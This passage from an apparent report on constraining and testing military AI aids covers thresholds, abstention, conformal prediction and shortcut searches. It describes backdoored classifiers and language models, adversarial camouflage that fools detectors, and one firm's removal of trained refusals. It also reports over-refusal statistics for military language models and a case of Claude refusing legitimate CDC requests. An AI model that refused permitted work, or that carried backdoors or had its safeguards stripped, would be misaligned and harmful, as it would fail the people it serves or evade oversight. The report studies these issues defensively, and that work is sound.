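| Reading of activations | Specialist auditors | Language models with open internals | Contains false details, and does not prove that the model used the information |

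## Limiting what the system is allowed to output

An explanation can help a person notice a bad output, but it does not stop the system from producing one. Designers can also limit the outputs directly, and most of these limits work even if nobody can explain the model. The drawback is usually that the system misses targets or the analyst has more work.

### Narrower tasks, fewer labels and fixed rules

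The simplest way to limit a system's output is to give it fewer tasks. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, compare this to training medical residents. A unit first fields the least risky capability, under supervision. The system records what it would have done with riskier capabilities, and testers use those records to decide whether to allow more. In its first months, the launcher aid could be limited to sorting photographs for analysts who still look at all of them, and logging which ones it would have left out. The team would then learn what the aid misses before anyone depended on it.

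Software can also enforce the intended use. The drone records its position, height and the time, so a few lines of code can switch off the flags at night, above 600 metres or outside the desert. This check cannot detect changes that the drone does not record, such as smoke or a new paint scheme.

Restricting the aid's labels keeps it from appearing to make legal judgements. It can output "mobile launcher", for example, but not "hostile" or "lawful target". A list that is too short causes errors, however. If the only labels are launcher, tanker and crane, the aid has to label a mobile bridge as one of the three.

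Fixed rules can be applied to the model's output. For example, a program could compare the coordinates of each flag with a list of protected sites and hold any flag within 500 metres of a hospital until a lawyer has looked at it. Testers can check this rule completely without understanding the model. Holding the flag is better than deleting it, because an enemy who learned that flags near hospitals are deleted would park launchers there.

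The rule works only if the list is accurate and up to date. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the director of the CIA later told Congress that several intelligence and military databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. A field hospital that opened last week may not be on any list. Each entry therefore needs a date and an owner, and the software should warn users when the list is older than an agreed limit.

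### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose the team raises the launcher aid's threshold from 0.8 until the false-alarm rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and detection falls from 95 to 85 per cent as a result. For the usual batch with 20 launchers, this means:

| Per 1,000 images | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 17 |
| Launchers missed by the aid | 1 | 3 |
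| False alerts | about 20 | about 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 78% |
| Analyst's time at 30 seconds per alert | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Launchers forwarded to the targeting staff | about 18 | about 16 |
| Other vehicles forwarded | about 2 | about 0.5 |

The last two rows again assume that the analyst confirms 95 per cent of true alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of false ones. With the stricter threshold, about 1 in 34 forwarded sightings is wrong, well within the targeting staff's limit of 1 in 20. But the staff learn of only 81 per cent of the launchers, and they asked for 85. With the original threshold, they learn of enough launchers but receive too many wrong sightings.

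A threshold between the two would meet both limits if, at that setting, the aid detected 90 per cent of launchers with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.9 per cent. If no threshold achieves that, the team needs a better model or the targeting staff must relax a requirement.

### Who should choose the threshold

Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the image shows a launcher, F the harm from a false flag and M the harm from a miss. Flagging is the better choice when the expected harm of flagging, (1 − p) × F, is no more than the expected harm of staying silent, p × M. That gives:

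p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

If the aid's score is an accurate probability, setting the threshold at 0.8 implies that a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, and setting it at 0.9 implies that it is nine times as bad. A developer who leaves the threshold at a default of 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will choose conservative settings, accepting more misses in return for fewer false positives. He bases this on Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. His argument is strong when applied to a weapon that attacks without further human intervention. It is less decisive for the launcher aid, because a flag only prompts an analyst to look, later checks can resolve the doubt, and a missed launcher can also kill civilians. The aid can therefore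 use a low threshold for flags while the standard for attacks stays strict, as long as the analyst has time to review the extra alerts.

Developers should measure detection and false alarms across the whole range of thresholds, because they have the technical skill to do so. The commander who will answer for the results should choose the threshold with a legal adviser and record the reasons. A commander might reasonably choose a lower threshold when the drone can fly back for a second look.

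Analysts will sometimes want to change the threshold themselves. If a launcher that the aid missed has just fired on their unit, they have good reason to lower the threshold to 0.5, a setting that perhaps nobody has tested. If the designers lock the threshold, the analysts may stop using the aid. A reasonable compromise is to let analysts choose from a range of tested settings, log every change, and have the aid return automatically to the approved setting after the mission.

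### Abstention

To the analyst, an image that scores just below the threshold looks the same as one of empty desert. Abstention is different because the aid reports that it cannot tell and passes the image to a person. Researchers call a classifier that can do this "selective". *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines the two measures that describe it, which for simple right-or-wrong answers are:

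coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Developers rank the cases by the model's confidence and set the cut-off that gives the coverage they want. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports the results for a classifier and 10,000 test images. It ranks the images by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over many labels:

| Images answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
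|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |

The first 1,000 refusals remove 427 errors, but the third 1,000 remove only 55. A team can also set a maximum error rate and accept the resulting coverage. With a maximum of 5 per cent, the classifier labelled 85 per cent of the images and got 2 per cent of those wrong.

Someone has to review the refused cases, and the analyst using the launcher aid has little time for them. With the stricter threshold, the analyst spends 11 of every 15 minutes on flags, which leaves time for about 8 more images. Refusing a tenth of the batch would add 50 minutes of work. Even marking as "unsure" only the images that score between the two thresholds would add about 17 images, including 2 launchers. The analyst would then have the same 39 images to review that were too many before,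 but could start with the strongest flags.

Abstention also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Its scores are calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten images that score 0.9 show launchers. Developers can check this on desert photographs kept out of training and lower the scores if they are too high. This correction may not work for photographs taken over snow, where the aid could give a tanker a score of 0.95, high enough to pass both the threshold and the abstention rule.

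### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction lets a system answer with a set of labels instead of one. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the usual method. Developers take n labelled examples not used in training. For each one, they calculate a misfit score, which measures how badly the correct label fits the model's output, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. They choose an acceptable miss rate α and set the cut-off τ to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose misfit score is at most τ.

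With 99 photographs and a miss rate of 10 per cent, τ is the 90th smallest score. If τ is 0.7, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph that the model rates 0.48 launcher, 0.41 tanker and 0.11 crane gets the set "launcher or tanker", so the analyst knows which two labels to distinguish between.

The method comes with a guarantee:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

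Here that means between 90 and 91 per cent (the upper limit assumes no tied scores). The proof needs no assumption about the model, which makes the method attractive for opaque ones. But it requires the new photograph to be exchangeable with the calibration photographs, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability distribution. The new photograph's misfit is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of ranking in the first 90.

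Like overall accuracy, the guarantee is an average over all images, so sets that always left out "launcher" could still contain the correct label 98 per cent of the time. Calibrating on launcher images alone fixes this, but a 95 per cent guarantee then requires at least 19 separate scenes.

The assumption of exchangeability fails in war because seasons change, units move and the enemy repaints its vehicles. The coverage guarantee can fail even if the vehicles look the same and only the proportion of launchers changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this by resampling medical images to change the mix of diagnoses, after which the prediction sets no longer reached the promised coverage.

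Researchers are trying to make the method work when conditions change. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested one approach on satellite images of 62 kinds of site from five world regions. The sets contained the right label 88.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent, with weaker results in Asia and Europe. The typical set had about seven labels, too many to help an analyst much. The test also used labelled images from every region, but a force entering a new country might have none from there.

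Conformal prediction is more promising where conditions repeat. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to give safety warnings during test flights, with a miss rate the user chooses. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines conformal prediction with abstention, so the system first rejects the least certain cases and then gives a set of possible labels for each remaining case.

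### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier divides its probability among the labels it knows, so it cannot report that an object fits none of them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, says that a model in use will inevitably encounter unknown kinds of target. One answer is open-set recognition, in which the system classifies known objects and rejects unknown ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a method that measures how far the activity in a network's second-to-last layer is from the patterns typical of each known class, then converts that distance into a probability of rejection. Open-set recognition is difficult to do well because there are far more unknown things than anyone can collect examples of.

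*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) shows the danger most clearly, using radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network was right 96.8 per cent of the time in familiar scenes but only 22.8 per cent of the time in new ones. Shaya then imitated a common gap in military reference libraries by training the network on images of 30 types from two downward viewing angles and of the other 10 from only one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified only 9.0 per cent of images of those 10 types at the angle missing from their training data, and mistook 89.5 per cent for one of the other 30 types.

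When no vehicle type had training images at the second angle, the network did better, at 22.4 per cent. When 30 types had them, it seems to have learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of those 30. It also named those 30 correctly 68.6 per cent of the time, so a user could easily conclude that the system worked at that angle. Shaya describes the misidentifications as confident but reports no confidence scores, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of them.

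Shaya proposes that the software compare the angle of a new image with that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This rule does not depend on scores. Armed forces already record the angle, and accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees of gap, so a team could use data to set the limit. The rule cannot help with a vehicle that is not in the library.

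Measures of unfamiliarity do not replace measures of confidence. When *ShiftGuard* ranked ordinary test images by their distance from the training data, the most trusted half contained 48 errors, compared with 8 when it ranked them by entropy. With a score that combined three signals, there were 34. It may be better to run the two checks separately and have the system abstain if either one flags the input.

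### Camouflage designed to fool the model

An enemy can try to push a score below the threshold. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on car roofs and filmed them from about 40 metres up. The detector's average score fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. Results from a drone over a car park varied more, from 21 to 75 per cent. The detector was old and the researchers knew its internal workings, so an enemy without that knowledge would probably do worse.

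A similar fall would lower a launcher's score from 0.91 to between 0.18 and 0.31, and the aid would neither flag it nor mark it as unsure. A stricter threshold helps the enemy, because the pattern then has to lower the score by less. An analyst who saw the launcher might well notice the strange pattern on it, but the analyst is never shown the image. The analyst could use the four spare minutes in each batch to check 8 unflagged images at random. With 3 missed launchers among 978 images, this would find one in only about one batch in 40. Over a week, such checks can reveal that something is going wrong, but they will rarely catch a particular launcher.

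*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) generates patterns from a fixed set of colours, which makes them closer to ordinary military camouflage. It presents them partly as a way for defence organisations to attack their own detectors before an enemy does, and does not claim that they work outdoors. Since both sides will keep adapting, Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure how quickly an adversary can find a new weakness and how quickly the developers can fix it.

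### Output filters for language models

Language models write free text, so a short list of labels cannot limit them in the same way. Designers can require the model to choose from a list of approved actions and use ordinary software to check any coordinates in its answer against the protected-site list. A filter, often a second model, can block a request or a draft answer. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse requests.

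Like the aid's flags, refusals can be wrong in both directions, because a model can refuse a question it should answer or answer one it should refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent of them and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 per cent. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic but likely to trigger a refusal, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. On the broader questions about military law in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), no model refused more than 2 per cent, but the refusals tended to involve high-stakes matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they should handle detainees.

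FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company builds military models, want to eliminate refusals. They are right that a soldier who needs to understand a terrorist group's tactics should get an answer. But "zero refusals" is as flawed a requirement as overall accuracy was for the launcher aid, because a model that helped with every unlawful request would meet it. A better requirement sets separate limits on refusals of lawful requests and answers to unlawful ones. When the system does refuse, it should direct the user to a person who can help.

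The military user can undo refusals whether they come from filters around a model or from its training. FitzGerald and colleagues note that filters are much easier to remove than trained behaviour. But they also modified one of their own models so that it answered 69.5 per cent of the questions instead of 3.0 per cent, with an average loss of only 2 per cent on other military tasks. Separate software should therefore enforce any limit that must hold, with controls on who can change it.

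### Limits from the supplier or from the military

Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which led to a dispute in two courts over who should set such limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the company's commercial product: training the model to behave in certain ways, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. In the version for national-security users, the monitoring safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The two bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

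The main argument for leaving limits to the military is that commanders have to know the system will work. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court's majority opinion cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The district court's order also records that a supplier's limits interfered with legitimate work in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

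The supplier, however, may know better than the customer where its model fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This is a claim about performance, like an aircraft maker's load limit. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, the January 2026 strategy's standard of "any lawful use" would permit too much. An armed force that sets all its own limits can also lift them under pressure without any outsider objecting. But a single supplier is a weak check, because the department may turn to others. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same maximum size as Anthropic's in July 2025.

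The courts have disagreed about the department's decision to label Anthropic a security risk. In August the district court found that the label was unlawful retaliation. In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

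It is reasonable to fear a sudden shutdown from trained refusals or from filters that can intervene, but not from a contract term that the supplier cannot enforce technically. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once the government had deployed them. Design teams can reduce the risk by keeping operational limits in software that the armed forces control, and by testing before fielding whether the model refuses the forces' own lawful tasks. They should also get the supplier's evidence of where the model fails. The military may have the authority to overrule a supplier's warning that its model is unfit for a use, but the legal review should first address the warning with test results.

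## Using explanations to find faults before formal testing

Test results can address a supplier's warning only for the conditions the testers tried. Developers can also use explanations to find out what a system relies on and predict where it will fail, while the system is still fairly easy to change. Such searches have found real faults, but mostly of kinds the searchers already suspected.

### What a clean test record proves

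Suppose the launcher aid classifies 300 photographs from separate scenes without an error. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The aid could therefore still fail about once in 100 images. At 1,000 images every 15 minutes, that would be about 40 errors an hour. After n trials without an error, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the team would need about 3,000 such trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the aid made one error, the team would need about 4,700 trials in total.

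A test result covers only conditions like those in the trials. Four kinds of terrain, three sun angles, three heights, five vehicle types and the presence or absence of a camouflage net make 360 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 108,000 photographs, and these would still not cover dust, snow or damaged vehicles.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that validation and test sets often contain the same misleading patterns as the training set. A model that relies on these patterns then keeps its high average accuracy throughout development, so the team overestimates how well it will perform elsewhere.

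### Obtain, verify, validate and accredit

Porter and colleagues argue that testers can reason about untried cases only if they know what drives the system's decisions. Testers know that pressure sets off a pressure mine, so they can tell without a trial that it will not distinguish farmers from soldiers. A robot sentry has a similar task, but testers cannot predict its mistakes until they know how it recognises an enemy.

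Their procedure therefore starts with a decision model, which here means an account of which information changes the system's decisions and how. It has four parts:

1. **Obtain** a decision model.
2. **Verify** it by predicting what the system will do and comparing the predictions with its behaviour, largely in simulation.
3. **Validate** it by checking the predictions in realistic conditions, including live trials.
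4. **Accredit** it, which means formally accepting it as good enough for a stated purpose.

The best way to obtain a decision model is through design. Testers can read the rules if engineers wrote them. When separate modules pass meaningful information to one another, testers can follow it even if each module is opaque. In a concept version of the launcher aid, testers could feed invented scores for "tube" and "boom" into the final formula, then add the network that produces those scores and test the two together.

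For a single opaque network, testers have to infer the decision model from data, using explanation methods that relate inputs to outputs. Porter and colleagues consider this less desirable. Inferring the model takes large amounts of realistic data, which the developers also want for training. Recorded data are also a poor substitute for live trials if the system can act, because a recording doesn't include what a drone would have seen if it had flown closer.

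Experts should read the decision model before expensive formal testing and reject it if it has obvious faults. For example, if a self-driving car relies on painted lines to find the edge of the road, experts can tell without a track test that it will not work on a gravel road.

During verification, testers look for behaviour they did not predict. Unexpected good behaviour is as much evidence against their model of how the system makes decisions as unexpected bad behaviour. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained where the ground rises at the edge of every road, usually because of a kerb. The car seems to detect edges perfectly until it comes to a cliff, where nothing rises, and drives off. It processes the cliff in the same way as every other edge, so the mistake is in the testers' beliefs about the car.

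Testers should choose trials for which rival models of how a system makes decisions predict different results. Suppose one tester thinks that the launcher aid relies on the missile tube and another thinks that it relies on the road. A thousand more photographs of launchers on roads would not show which tester is right, but a few of launchers on open sand might.

Simulation is the weakest step. Testers can't judge whether a simulation is realistic enough until they know which features of the world matter to the system, and that is what they are trying to find out. Porter and colleagues suggest alternating between simulation and limited live trials, using each to correct the other. They published the procedure in 2020 as a roadmap and left much of the technical detail to later papers.

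### A fault search on the launcher aid

Suppose the training set has 800 photographs of launchers, 776 of them taken on roads because the exercises followed roads. Of the 3,200 photographs without a launcher, only 480 show a road. The developers set aside a fifth of the photographs for testing. These include 160 of launchers, about five of them off the road. The aid could miss all five and still detect 97 per cent of the launchers in the test.

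A developer draws heatmaps for 100 correctly flagged launchers and notices that in 63 of them the brightest area is on the road. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof. The team then edits the photographs to separate the vehicle from its background, and counts the flags:

| Edited photographs (100 of each) | Flags before the fix | Flags after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher moved to another stretch of road | 96 | 95 |
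| Launcher moved to open sand | 41 | 89 |
| Road with the launcher removed | 12 | 1 |
| Fuel tanker on a road | 38 | 7 |
| The same tanker on open sand | 6 | 5 |

The first row is a control. The aid flagged all 100 original photographs, so cutting and pasting alone removed 4 flags. Moving the launcher to sand removed another 55. The road also led the aid to flag tankers as launchers, so the same shortcut causes both misses and false alarms.

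In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this reliance with a "spurious score", the share of images that switch to the suspect label when the suspect feature is added. They counted a model as relying on a feature if its score was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score was below 0.1. The aid left 94 of the tankers on sand unflagged. If it flags 32 of those when they are shown on a road, its score is 32 ÷ 94, or 0.34. That is between the two thresholds, so the aid relies partly on roads.

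Someone who knows how launchers operate has to judge whether the road counts as a shortcut, because the number alone can't show this. Heavy launchers do travel by road, and a human analyst would reasonably look there first. But crews also hide launchers away from roads, and an enemy who noticed that the aid favours roads would do so more often. Adebayo and colleagues also say that medical images need this kind of expert judgement.

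To fix the fault, the team photographs launchers on sand and other vehicles on roads. It then weights the photographs in training so that roads are equally common with and without launchers. The new photographs need to come from several sites, or the aid may learn to recognise the site instead. The team keeps the edited images out of training, because the aid could learn to spot the pasted edges.

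After retraining, the team repeats the edits with new photographs, tests the aid on real scenes from a place not in its training data, and reruns the earlier tests. The team also draws new heatmaps, since the retrained model may rely on a different shortcut, such as the shadow under the vehicle.

Here, counting the backgrounds would have raised the same suspicion without a heatmap. Explanations are more useful when nobody has recorded the feature in question. In either case, the real evidence comes from the edited images.

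### Guided Zoom and look-alike aircraft

Turek reports that Guided Zoom raised a classifier's accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. This is probably the best-known case of an explanation method correcting a classifier. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly higher final figure of 89.1 per cent. The test covered 100 aircraft variants and about 3,000 images, so the method classified about 40 to 50 more images correctly.

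The researchers first found the patch of each training image that most supported a correct answer. They blacked it out, found the next most important patch, and repeated this once. They then trained a second network to recognise aircraft from the patches alone. For a new image, this second network scores the evidence for each of the first network's three or five best guesses. The final answer comes from a weighted combination of both networks' scores.

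With a stronger starting network, the gain was smaller, from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent. Some of the gain may come simply from giving a second network a close-up view. No person read the explanations, and the developers did not learn of any fault they could repair.

Guided Zoom would also be a poor way to find the road shortcut, because it treats evidence as reasonable if it resembles the evidence behind correct answers in training. If the launcher aid relied on roads for most of its correct answers in training, a patch of road would count as good evidence of a launcher.

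### Finding poisoned classifiers

Someone who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor in a model, which then works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the image. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested whether people could tell poisoned classifiers from clean ones.

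Their 15 participants had a computer science background and basic knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 10 classifiers with the answers, then judged 50 more. The researchers divided them into three groups of five:

| Tool | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Full tool, which made suspicious patterns visible and let users test them | 89% |
| Basic version, with noisier patterns | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean images | 52% |

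Participants with saliency maps did little better than they would have by guessing, assuming half the classifiers were poisoned. This is unsurprising, because a map cannot highlight a trigger that is not in the image. Participants with the full tool could identify a suspect patch and then check whether it changed the classifier's answers, much as the launcher team did with its edited photographs. The differences are large, but each group had only five people, and the classifiers came from the simplest set in a government competition and had only patch triggers.

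According to Turek, a person using such a tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. He recommended that automated systems sort the models and that people make the final decision.

The competition was part of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful automated approach. It works backwards from a model to the input that sets off the backdoor. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and no team could remove a backdoor and be certain that the model was clean.

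The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself from patterns in its data, such as cows always appearing on grass. An enemy can exploit these as it can planted Trojans. The launcher aid's preference for roads would be an example, so a team that searches for backdoors may also find such shortcuts.

People still have to recognise what a tool recovers. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at pictures of recovered triggers and chose which of eight descriptions matched each one. With one TrojAI team's method, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 85 per cent a fork, but only 5 per cent recognised elephant skin and 3 per cent an apple. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The method had the second-highest average in the competition, and most of the other methods also did badly on textures.

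Good detection scores can also be fragile. Four detectors separated poisoned from clean language models perfectly when the triggers almost always worked. On a small set of models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. Detectors for question-answering models declined much less in a similar comparison. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. A team that buys a language model cannot count on finding a backdoor by inspecting it.

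### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help units learn from exercises. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), adapted it for people assessing an AI agent. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator describes the setting.
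2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, they review what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor says what did happen.
5. An assessor says why, using the explanation.
6. An assessor writes down the lesson from that decision.
7. At the end, an assessor writes down the lessons from all the decisions together.

The researchers asked participants to predict the agent's action before seeing the action or its explanation. They wanted people to question the agent instead of going along with it.

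Researchers tested the review process on an agent that played a strategy game and chose its moves by searching a tree of possible futures. The participants knew such games but had no background in AI. All of them saw the same explanations, but only some followed the review process. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who did not.

The researchers compared the reports with ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning, because more reports would help little if the extra ones were false. Participants who followed the review had significantly higher recall and precision, meaning that they found more of the ten flaws and a larger share of their reports was correct.

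Both groups had explanations, so the experiment measures the value of the review, not of the explanations. An earlier study by the same team, with 124 participants and a simpler game, compared explanations directly. Only a combination of two types helped people understand the agent significantly better than no explanation did, and their success at predicting its moves varied widely from one decision to the next.

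The agent's design also made a difference. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who examined an agent that planned ahead made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, including 9 reports of flaws. The 11 who examined an agent without such a plan made 20, including 4 reports of flaws. This modestly supports Porter and colleagues' preference for obtaining a decision model through design.

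Dodge and colleagues intended the review for agents that make a series of decisions. A launcher team could use the prediction step with little effort by having developers write down whether they expect the aid to flag each photograph, and why, before they see its heatmap. No one has tested whether this would help developers find faults in an image classifier.

### Heatmaps that do not depend on the model

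A heatmap can mislead a developer by looking sensible for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer. This destroys what the network learned, so its heatmaps should change drastically. Plain gradient maps did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, produces maps that mostly trace the outlines in the picture, and these barely changed when the researchers randomised the later layers.

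The launcher team can run this check in an afternoon. If the heatmap of a scrambled aid still neatly outlines the vehicle, the team should choose another explanation method.

A method can pass and still raise false alarms. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a text tag in the image and others to ignore it. They then measured how closely each heatmap matched a perfect map of the tag, where 1 is identical. These are the results for a dog-breed classifier:

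| Method | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag about equally strongly whether or not the model used it. The difference was larger on X-rays of hands, but the maps still highlighted the tag somewhat for models that ignored it. The 63 heatmaps that highlighted the road could likewise have done so because of its sharp edges, so the launcher team would have been wrong to retrain the aid on that evidence alone.

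### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The launcher team knew to look at the road because a developer noticed it. Adebayo and colleagues also tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the models that relied on one:

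| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations usefully made people somewhat more doubtful, but without a warning, no type of explanation led them to reject the faulty models. Even with a warning, only explanations based on named concepts did, and only for shortcuts that people could see. The concept method also requires someone to name the suspect concept beforehand.

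Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even when the researchers knew about them. In the launcher project, a similar fault could arise if one drone with a slightly soft lens took most of the launcher photographs. A heatmap would then be bright across the whole background, and a developer would have no reason to suspect the lens.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed part of this conclusion, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective for detecting shortcuts that the user does not know about. It also proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. This comparison would help a team choose a method, but a developer still has to notice what the explanation contains.

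*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method meant to make such faults easier to notice. Several AI models describe in words the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. A language model then picks out the concepts that recur, and a person reviews the list. A similar tool for the launcher aid could describe the highlighted areas of 2,000 flagged images. A developer who would never have suspected roads might well notice that "asphalt" came up in most of the descriptions. However, the researchers evaluated their method only on sound, and blur would be missing from the list if the models describing the images never mentioned it.

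*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where in each image a trained vision model relies on a shortcut, and tests whether changing those regions affects the model's performance. The method needs no retraining, so a team could try it on a model it had bought. But it starts from attributes already identified by someone, so it does not solve the problem of finding shortcuts that no one suspects.

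### Which undesirable outputs a search can catch

How well a search works depends on the cause of the output more than on the output itself:

| Undesirable output of the launcher aid | Prospects of catching it before formal testing |
|---|---|
| It flags a tanker or crane as a launcher | Good if the cause is visible and someone thinks to edit it; poor for causes such as blur |
| It fails to flag a launcher | Similar, but only for launchers that the team has photographed and labelled |
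| It flags a parked vehicle in one photograph and not the next | Good, by making small changes to the image; no explanation needed |
| It gives a high score in an unfamiliar place | Partial: the team can predict failures from a known shortcut, but cannot list every unfamiliar place |
| Its explanation highlights something that did not drive the score | Good, by covering the highlighted area and by randomising the model |
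| It gives a wrong answer when a planted trigger appears | Fair for visible patches; poor for textures and unreliable triggers |

A search for shortcuts cannot replace the trials in the first part of the calculation above, because it does not measure the failure rate. A team that finds and repairs five shortcuts does not know whether a sixth remains. But the team can use what it found to choose which conditions the testers should try first, such as launchers on sand, and use a limited number of trials on those.

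These searches also leave out the analyst. An aid that relies on the missile tube will still sometimes mistake a crane's boom for one, and the analyst's response to the flag determines whether that error reaches the targeting staff.

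## How military users respond to AI advice

The launcher aid's requirements assume that analysts will dismiss at least 90 per cent of false alerts. The team needs to know whether this is realistic before it adds explanations, or it will not be able to tell what they changed. Few experiments have tested military users, and most of those used trainees. In one, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. In another, trainee officers made about equally good decisions with correct AI labels, wrong labels or no labels.

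### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The researchers selected the civilians from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

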